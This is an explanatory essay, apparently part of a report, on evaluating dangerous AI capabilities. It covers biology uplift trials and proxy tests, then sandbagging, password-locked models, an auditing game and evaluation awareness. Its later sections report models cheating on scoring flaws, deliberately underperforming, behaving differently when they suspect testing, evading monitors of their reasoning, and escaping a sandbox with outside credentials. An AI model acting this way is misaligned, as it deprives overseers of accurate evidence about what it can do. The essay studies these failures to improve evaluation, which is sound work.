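More trials don't resolve disagreements about what the model may use or what counts as a success. Most evaluators limit how much computing power a model can use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks models can solve, and how fast AI appears to be improving. A success rate measured under a tight limit may be precise but much lower than the rate a well-funded attacker would achieve.

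Work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown that scoring rules can have an even larger effect. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is uncertain because the number of tasks is limited. METR's interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 6.5.

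For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The largest figure is more than 23 times the smallest, a much wider range than the sampling error for Mythos. Running the same tasks a thousand more times would hardly narrow this range, because the model would presumably keep cheating and METR would still have to decide how to count those runs.

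A run in which the model cheats doesn't show that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the run as a failure and accept a lower estimate. But it doesn't show that the model can't do the task either, because the model may have cheated only because that was easier. An evaluator who wants to claim to have shown a capability should therefore use the lowest estimate, while one who wants to rule it out has to allow for the highest. Evaluators could reduce the difference between the estimates by fixing the flaws that the model exploited and rerunning those tasks.

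## Testing a capability through substitutes

Evaluators can fix and rerun a flawed task only if they can stage it. They can usually stage hacking tasks, because a model that attacks a private copy of a system harms nobody. But they can't ask people to build a biological weapon. The law forbids it almost everywhere, an accident could infect people outside the laboratory, and anyone who succeeded would know how to do it again. Evaluators can't learn from past cases either. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, so informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

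Evaluators therefore rely on proxy tests, which measure something safer or easier to test in place of the capability of concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a capability threshold that most large developers share in some form. A model meets the threshold if it gives people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other available resources in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat. Any one proxy test covers only part of this, so the Forum recommends combining several, though it says nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

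### From exam questions to laboratory trials

Biology tests range from written questions that a computer can score in minutes to laboratory work that takes months. Evaluators need extra assumptions to infer anything about weapons from any of these tests, and they need different assumptions for a pass than for a failure.

| Proxy test | A pass suggests danger only if | A failure reassures only if |
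|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Lack of knowledge is what stops people | Nobody could do the work with a model that lacks this knowledge |
| Troubleshooting questions | A novice could describe the problem and act on the answer | Users have no other way to solve such problems |
| Simulated tasks on a computer | A result that looks right on the screen would work in a laboratory | The model had the tools that an attacker would give it |
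| Uplift trials with harmless materials | The harmless work is about as hard as the dangerous work | Participants used the model as well as a determined attacker would |

A model's correct answers to knowledge questions are doubtful evidence that it could help an untrained person do laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that the main barrier for such a person is often skill rather than knowledge. The paper reports a small pilot trial with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work.

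Troubleshooting tests are closer to practice because the test-taker has to work out what to do about an experiment that has gone wrong. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from SecureBio. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%. The novices may not all have used the latest models, but their lower score suggests that they failed to draw out much of what a model can do on this test.

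In the next kind of test, the model does part of the work itself. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that models acting as agents could begin to use specialized biological software, which might reduce the expertise needed to use it. Starting a program is a necessary step towards a working design, but far from sufficient. The researchers call for further tests of whether agents can design anything with the software.

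Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran such a trial with eight sets of computer-based tasks. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the average scores as about 17% with models and 5% without. (The ratio of these rounded averages is 3.4, somewhat below 4.16.) The relative gain was large, but novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong. Models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, as on the virology test.

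Failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task to do the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumption is false if there is a route to the goal that the evaluators didn't anticipate. For example, a model that can't explain what a race condition is might still remove one by copying a pattern from similar code. As with elicitation, they think evaluators could more easily justify the assumption for misuse by people than for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes that no person would take.

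### When a test measures something other than its name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can give the same score every time, with a small standard error, and still have poor construct validity.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, give an example from cybersecurity. A test of "vulnerability research" might give a model code with a flaw that it must exploit to reach a hidden piece of text. If the model remembers the answer from its training or finds it on the web, the test measures whether it can use a known flaw, not whether it can discover a new one. OpenAI worried that remembered answers had affected Astra's score on ExploitBench. Evaluators could cut off internet access, but that would make the test less realistic because real attackers have it.

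Gekker and colleagues recommend starting from the decision the test is meant to inform. The evaluator works out who might cause harm and how, then picks the abilities that are bottlenecks for attackers, cover the hardest part of the work, or let an attack grow much larger. Basic programming would be a poor choice for a test about malware developers, who can already program. Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute is much more damaging once the results are in.

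The name "Virology Capabilities Test" could refer to the ability to answer an expert's question or the ability to guide an amateur through an experiment. The test measures the first directly. Experiments are needed to find out whether its scores also indicate much about the second, and one large trial has examined this.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, run by the research nonprofit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous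 requests, were off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they learned which group they were in.

The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

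There were five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three made up a "core sequence" that models the work of building a virus from its genetic code. For safety, Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody practised the whole process. The rates for single tasks below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

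| Completed | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The difference in the core sequence, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance as the main outcome, was not statistically significant. Neither was the difference on any single task, though the difference in growing cells came close. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant (80% against 63%), but that comparison leaves out people who gave up.

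Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. Participants with AI got further on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more participants completed the step with AI than without it. Those with AI also grew cells successfully about six days earlier.

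### Why the trial leaves the question open

An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 means the AI model could make novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. The main outcome is no clearer, because by a standard calculation the counts of 5 and 4 are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

Developers haven't defined a "meaningful" effect, so it's unclear whether that range includes one. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" uplift is ambiguous and that each developer has to use its own judgement. A post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026) gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The 2025 trial probably rules out a gain of that size in the core sequence for the models it tested. But it doesn't rule out a gain of 5 points, which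 would raise the share of novices who finish from about 7% to about 12%.

The trial was also unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore a mistake to report the result as "AI doesn't help novices" or to treat the 1.42 as an established uplift.

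The trial may have been easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. It was easier because the organizers supplied the laboratory, simplified the DNA task and used a harmless virus that, Active Site notes, is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home. A determined person might also use the models better, since 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

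One possible reason the models didn't help more is that novices lack practical skill that a chatbot can't convey in text. Participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models also frequently produced wrong sequences and named the wrong materials in the DNA task. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND, a think tank, later analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Better models could remove the obstacle of incorrect advice even if the novices' manual skill stayed the same.

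Most of the trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. Developers have since replaced all of them, and no comparable public trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by late 2026. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about current models, which might well avoid the errors it recorded. The results of the internet-only group should stay useful for longer, because they show how often novices succeed without AI, which experts disagreed about a good deal before the trial.

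Anthropic's own trials are more recent, but most of them measure something else. In 2025 Anthropic tested scientists with doctorates on a written virology task, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial that it reported alongside Claude Mythos Preview, biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario and averaged 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% without, a ratio of about 1.7. Judges found none of the plans fully viable. Both ratios are higher than 1.42, but they come from experts writing plans rather than novices handling cells, so they can't show that uplift grew between mid-2025 and 2026.

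The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' study is sharper because both studies tested novices. Models multiplied novices' accuracy by 4.16 on computer-based tasks, but multiplied their success in the laboratory by perhaps 1.42. The two intervals don't quite overlap, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Using the computer result to estimate laboratory uplift would probably have given too high a figure, at least for mid-2025 models.

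### Chains of steps

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a proxy test usually covers only some of them. Suppose a project has five necessary steps and people succeed at each 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

If the steps are linked, multiplying their pass rates gives the wrong total, as with the milestone method. When 80% of people pass each step, 80% complete the project if the same people pass every time, but nobody does if a different fifth fails each step.

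In the laboratory trial, multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks greatly underestimated the share of participants who completed all of them. The internet-only group's rates on the cell, DNA and virus tasks give 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12, or about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. For the group with AI, multiplication gives about 2.0%, but 5.2% completed all three.

Part of the discrepancy arises because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. The 12% who produced it had therefore already passed the cell task, and multiplying by 55% counts that task twice. Without the double counting, the estimates rise to 2.2% and 2.9%, which are still too low. The rest of the discrepancy is probably because careful, persistent people tend to do well at every task, though with only nine people finishing, luck may also have contributed.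 When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they allowed for a moderate correlation between growing cells and producing the virus. This raised their forecast for the internet-only group to 18.8%, from the 13% that simple multiplication would have given.

Links between steps also affect how uplift accumulates. If a model raises the success rate at each of five independent steps from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing the project nearly doubles, from 33% to 59%. Similarly, an uplift of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would compound to almost 2.9. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, using a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between participants.

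If people succeed at one necessary step only 5% of the time and the model doesn't help with it, help with the other steps can't raise their overall success rate above 5%. An average score across steps would hide this, which is a good reason to follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice and test bottlenecks separately. An evaluator who is wrong about which step is the bottleneck may also badly misjudge the danger.

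### Passing easy tests and the "zone of ambiguity"

For several years, developers had a simple argument for safety that depended on their models failing biology tests. A model that knew less than a biologist about basic laboratory work was unlikely to give an amateur a biologist's skills.

Like the race-condition test with the lenient checker, an easy proxy gives strong evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model fails, but only weak evidence that it has the capability if it passes. Suppose that 99% of models that could help a novice would pass a knowledge test, but so would 60% of models that couldn't. If an evaluator's credence that a model could help a novice starts at 20%, a failure would lower it to 0.6%, but a pass would raise it only to 29%.

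A harder test has the opposite weakness. Suppose that 60% of capable models pass it and 5% of the others do. A pass alone would raise her credence from 20% to 75%, but a failure alone would lower it only to about 10%, because many capable models fail too. If the model passes the easy test and fails the hard one, and the two results are independent given whether the model has the capability, her credence ends up at about 15%. A developer who wants safeguards above 5% would still want them, but 15% is far too low to call the capability "likely".

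Anthropic was in much the same position with real models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of its rewritten policy, uses biological risk as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models knew enough biology to pass most tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these tests were not enough to argue strongly that it was high. Anthropic had supported the Active Site trial hoping for better evidence, and considered the results ambiguous too.

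Anthropic had applied its safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act. It now thinks that its own uncertainty leaves "a weak external case" for such action. This is a plausible account of the politics, but it doesn't follow that others should wait. Under the cost rule, a credence of 15% is enough to justify many precautions, so the ambiguity is a serious obstacle mainly for people who expect proof before they act.

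### Harder tests and slower answers

The obvious remedy is to use tests that more closely resemble the real task. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can reuse a question set on every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. But models now master most question sets within months, so the difference in yearly cost is smaller than this suggests.

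Delay is the bigger problem. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Anthropic also complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

Detecting a smaller effect requires a larger trial. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the kind of test that Hong and colleagues planned, researchers would need about 350 people in each group instead of about 75. They could use fewer if they measured how far each participant got rather than whether they finished. Hong and colleagues recommend this approach, which revealed differences that the main outcome missed. But reaching a late step is itself a proxy for finishing, and in the DNA task the group with AI was ahead at every step except the last.

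In its post, METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year alongside the quick tests, so that developers can use each trial to judge how far to trust the quick tests until the next one. This seems the most practical compromise, but developers would release some models before anybody knows what a trial would have found. METR accepts this only where a developer can still correct its mistake after release, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights would have to run the trial first.

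Lack of money need not prevent more of these trials. In autumn 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government's share alone could pay for dozens of trials like Active Site's, if the lab chose to run them. According to METR's post, the main barrier is a shortage of people who can organize such studies. Trials with teams of experts will probably be much harder than trials with novices, according to the same post, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

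### Whether warning signs come in time

If the decisive tests are slow, developers need to know when to start them. They can look for precursor capabilities, which a model should acquire before the dangerous one. A developer can begin to prepare as soon as a precursor appears, much as Google DeepMind does when a model reaches an alert threshold.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, testing for a precursor works only if the dangerous capability depends on it, since otherwise a model could become dangerous without any warning. The precursor must also appear early enough, and evaluators must test often enough to notice it. The order is sometimes fairly predictable. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before complicated ones with a hidden back door. But researchers generally have no good method for predicting the order in which abilities appear, or how much additional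 training separates them. Two abilities may even appear together because the same improvement produces both.

The laboratory trial offers some support for the idea of precursors. Participants with AI were ahead at nearly all of the intermediate steps but not in completing the core sequence, roughly as one would expect if models help with parts of a process before they help with the whole. But the trial covers one group of people and one generation of models, so it can't establish that help with the whole process will follow, or how soon.

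How early a warning sign must appear depends on how long the developer takes to respond. Active Site's last session was on August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months later, on February 18, 2026. If a developer then needed three more months to build safeguards, a warning sign in that trial would have had to come at least nine months before the first dangerous model. In its post, METR therefore urges developers to build and test safeguards before any trial shows that they are needed. A developer that has done so only has to switch them on, so it needs much less warning. The warning would still come too late if the precursor and the dangerous capability first appeared in the same model and the developer had already published that model's weights.

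## When a model fails a test that it could have passed

How much a failed test should reassure a developer depends largely on the test's catch rate, the share of capable models that pass it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and she gives it a test that incapable models never pass. If the test catches 95% of capable models, a failure lowers her estimate to about 2%. If it catches 60%, a failure lowers it only to about 15%.

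Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are capable. The better test misses 15 of them, so 15 of the 715 models that fail it are capable (about 2%). The worse test misses 120, so 120 of the 820 that fail it are capable (about 15%). A developer that wants safeguards whenever its credence that a model is capable exceeds 5% could drop them after a failure only if the test catches at least 88% of capable models.

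Usually nobody knows the catch rate. If the evaluator thinks 95% and 60% are equally plausible, then after a failure she should put the probability that the model has the capability at about 9%. To get much lower, she has to learn more about the test or give the model a different one.

### Weak elicitation, refusal and sandbagging

A capable model can fail a test because of weak elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, exploited 5% of the memory faults on one test, then 71% with better tools. More effort at elicitation reduces this problem, and evaluators can check for it with a positive control.

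A model can also fail because it refuses, since developers train models to decline dangerous requests. A refusal is hardly evidence that the model lacks the capability. If capable and incapable models would both refuse every question, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evaluator's credence stays at 30%. Scoring refusals as wrong answers would make a model that declined to answer look as if it didn't know the answers.

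A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could, by its own choice or on instruction. Refusals are usually easy to see, but sandbagging can look like ordinary mistakes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it could arise. A model might hide an ability for strategic reasons, or a dishonest developer might train it to fail. A careful developer could also cause it by accident, if training meant to stop refusals removed only the open ones and left the model quietly underperforming.

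More testing does little to rule out sandbagging. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model would sandbag on every test, and that each test otherwise has an independent 95% chance of detecting the capability. One failure lowers the evaluator's credence that the model is capable from 30% to about 6%. A hundred failures can't lower it below about 4%, because a model that always sandbags would fail them all. If the chance of sandbagging is 20%, the credence can't fall below about 8%. If safeguards are required at a credence of 5% or more, no number of failures would then justify dropping them.

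### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

To measure a catch rate, researchers need models that fail a test despite having the ability it tests. Natural examples are rare, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with how well the model did when given the password.

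Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden if the model possesses it but the evaluators don't know a reasonable prompt that brings it out.

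The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. When a task required a long answer, further training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also tended to recover performance on other kinds locked in the same model, even when each kind had its own password.

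However, the method depended on the quality of the demonstrations. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well below their own best. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to draw out dangerous capabilities.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This requires a way to recognise correct answers, but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics. There, the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely found a correct answer, so it had few successes to learn from. The same difficulty could arise with a dangerous capability. Evaluators may have nobody who can demonstrate the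 hardest tasks, and a model that never succeeds by chance cannot improve through reinforcement learning.

These were also small models with an artificial lock. In a separate experiment on a toy task, models that learned to hide the ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that the researchers locked afterwards. They still unlocked eventually, but a capability that a model hides for more complicated reasons might be harder to recover.

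### An auditing game with five models

Later studies with locked models, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025, mostly still tested whether evaluators could recover a hidden ability. Evaluators also need to know whether they can tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this with a game between two teams of three or four people.

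One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless they received a hidden trigger. One of these did so on many kinds of task, and the other only on hacking exercises. The other three models were honest, though some had odd, harmless habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages. The second team received the models without being told which were which, and had to estimate the probability that each was sandbagging. It could compare them with a weaker model it knew was honest.

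In the first phase, the detectors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models, but at only 25% for the model that sandbagged broadly, which they called "the only model that should be deployed".

In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. Their credence that the broad sandbagger was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%, but they still classified only two models correctly because they ran out of time to try the method on every model and task. A later analysis found that training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models.

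Training the models on other tasks didn't work, nor did training them to stop refusing. Evaluators therefore need a correct answer to the kind of problem on which the model is hiding its ability.

The successful method also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less when evaluators only want to rule out a capability. If training on a single demonstration makes a model much better at a dangerous task, they should use the higher score, whether the model was hiding the ability or just needed an example to use it. An attacker who can train the model could make the same improvement. If attackers can't train it, the higher score may exaggerate the danger, but that is the safer error for a developer worried about missing a dangerous capability.

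The method worked on both models, but that is weak evidence that it would work on most sandbagging models. By the arithmetic used earlier for runs of failures, a method that works on only 22% of them would succeed on two in a row about 5% of the time. Both models also came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that artificially locked models may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag on their own. But the team that made these two models was trying hard to defeat detection, which most developers presumably don't do.

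### Signs that models recognise tests

To fail deliberately only during tests, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested. Recognizing this is called evaluation awareness, and developers reported more of it in 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how they would behave in real use. thezvi reports from OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

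A model's comments about being tested are an imperfect measure of whether it recognises a test. Notes published online as *Evaluation Awareness* report that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise more to changes in how often the model refused and how it worded its refusals than to a large change in its reasoning about tests. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

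Anthropic therefore also looks at models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being evaluated appears connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct a test result without knowing which way it is wrong.

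Some outside evidence suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated, and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, chose the change most likely to have an effect, and calls the findings tentative.

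Researchers can also directly reduce a model's awareness of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in the 2025 model. In some cases the model then misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker reports that covert behaviour also increased when researchers removed reasoning about tests. All three experiments measured misbehaviour, so they don't establish how much this awareness lowers scores on tests of ability.

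### How developers check for sandbagging

The usual check is to monitor a model's written reasoning, in the hope that a model planning to fail would mention the plan. To test the monitors, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without being caught. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model remained undetected and was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall.

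Astra's success at evading the monitors makes a clean report from them much less informative. If they miss nearly all covert sandbagging, a clean report is about equally likely whether or not the model sandbags covertly, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. OpenAI acknowledged in the card, as quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried to sandbag covertly "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing so on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. That is one employee's suspicion, but a clean report would be only weak evidence against it.

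For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic combined monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from inside the company, outside testing and study of the model's internal activity, according to Help Net Security. In the auditing game, simple classifiers trained to find signs of deception in models' internal activity did better than reading transcripts, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. The people trying to identify the deceptive models did not trust the classifiers enough to rely on them, although doing so would have made their predictions somewhat more accurate.

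Anthropic's risk reports show how much can depend on these checks. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) based part of its argument on the model's weak abilities in sabotage and deception, but admitted that it lacked "high confidence in our elicitation" of them. Its February 2026 Risk Report again cited limited abilities, this time in long software tasks, and added a section on whether sandbagging could distort that evidence. Such an argument is only as strong as the claim that the model was trying. The report also discusses evaluation awareness and the realism of tests, as part of the case that the model could not undermine Anthropic's assessment of the model's aims.

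### Why awareness weakens a failure more than a success

A model that recognises a test can fail it on purpose, but it still can't do a task beyond its ability. Awareness of the test therefore lowers the catch rate without making incapable models much more likely to pass. Suppose the evaluator again starts at 30%, and 2% of incapable models pass by luck.

| Share of capable models that pass | Credence after a failure | Credence after a pass |
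|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 95% |
| 60% | 15% | 93% |
| 30% | 23% | 87% |

If the catch rate (the share of capable models that pass) is 60% instead of 95%, a model that fails is seven times as likely to have the capability. The likelihood after a pass is almost the same at either rate, unless models use their knowledge of the test to cheat, which raises the share of incapable models that pass.

Two results for Mythos 5.2 illustrate the difference. Help Net Security reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws. Suspecting that it was being tested couldn't have given the model that skill, though it might have remembered some of the flaws from training. In another test, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened environment and gave it tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1%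 of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The low figure may reflect better behaviour, but the model would also have had a reason to stay inside if it suspected that it was being tested.

### Removing refusals, training further and leaving a margin

OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, which addresses refusal, the simplest cause of misses. This doesn't fix weak tools, and the auditing game suggests that it may not remove sandbagging either.

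If a model still refuses some questions, evaluators can count the refusals as successes. OpenAI did this in GPT-6 Astra's biology tests, using classifiers of the model's internal activity to identify the refusals, and called the result a conservative upper bound. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. If 70% is still below the level of concern, the model would have scored below that level even if it had answered all 20 refused questions correctly.

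The bound is conservative only about refusals that the classifiers detect. It still counts deliberately wrong answers as wrong, so a sandbagging model could score far below its true ability. The bound can also rise without any increase in ability. If a later model answered with the same accuracy but refused 40 questions instead of 20, its bound would be about 78%.

Judging by the experiments with locked models, further training is the best response to hidden ability, but it requires either correct demonstrations or attempts by the model that sometimes succeed. Evaluators can supply these for many hacking exercises. For a new kind of weapon, they may have neither, and creating a demonstration could be dangerous.

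Evaluators can also make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in its automated audits and added a filter for realism, and found across ten models that both changes reduced signs of evaluation awareness. But the models may only have voiced their suspicion less often. Elsewhere, Anthropic concedes that selecting transcripts in which a model doesn't mention being tested is far from enough to establish how it would behave outside a test.

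A developer that can't remove these errors can leave a safety margin below the threshold. The alert at 35% in the race-condition example allowed only for models' progress between rounds of testing. If better elicitation could add 20 points, the alert should go off at 15%. This works when developers know roughly how large the elicitation gap can be. If the gap could be as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 66 points, even a model that scored zero would have to set off the alert.

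Such a margin doesn't protect against sandbagging, because a model that can imitate a weaker one can score below any alert threshold the developer sets. In the auditing game, a 70-billion-parameter model gave answers much like those of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Developers can instead keep safeguards in place despite a reassuring result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states "with some uncertainty" that the model can't functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards on the publicly available version. In cybersecurity, where it had found greater capability, it gave the classifiers that block dangerous requests a wider margin, accepting that they would also block some harmless ones. If the model failed another test, these safeguards would weaken only if the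 developer relaxed them in response.

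## How expert judgement is gathered and combined with test results

A developer can't work out from test scores alone how likely a model is to be hiding an ability, or how wide a safety margin should be. So developers usually ask experts, such as virologists, professional hackers and forecasters, to judge these things. The experts do several jobs, and someone good at one may be poor at another.

### Five jobs for experts

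| What the expert does | What this can support | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probes the model | The model can do a task, if the expert records a genuine success | The expert may have done the hard part herself |
| Grades its output | An answer meets a written standard | An answer that looks good on paper may not work in practice |
| Sets the threshold | Some abilities would matter more than others to an attacker | The expert may be wrong about what stops attackers |
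| States a probability | A credence, where no test settles the matter | Nobody may ever learn whether the estimate was good |
| Advises on the finding | The evidence as a whole does or doesn't fit the wording of the threshold | The advice may mix up how likely a capability is with how bad a mistake would be |

Probing gives the strongest evidence, but it needs a comparison. If a skilled hacker breaks into a system in two hours with a model's help, evaluators should also measure how long she takes without it.

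Evaluators can check graders by having two people mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks, then comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 82% agreement between graders with that pass rate is not evidence that they can tell good answers from bad ones.

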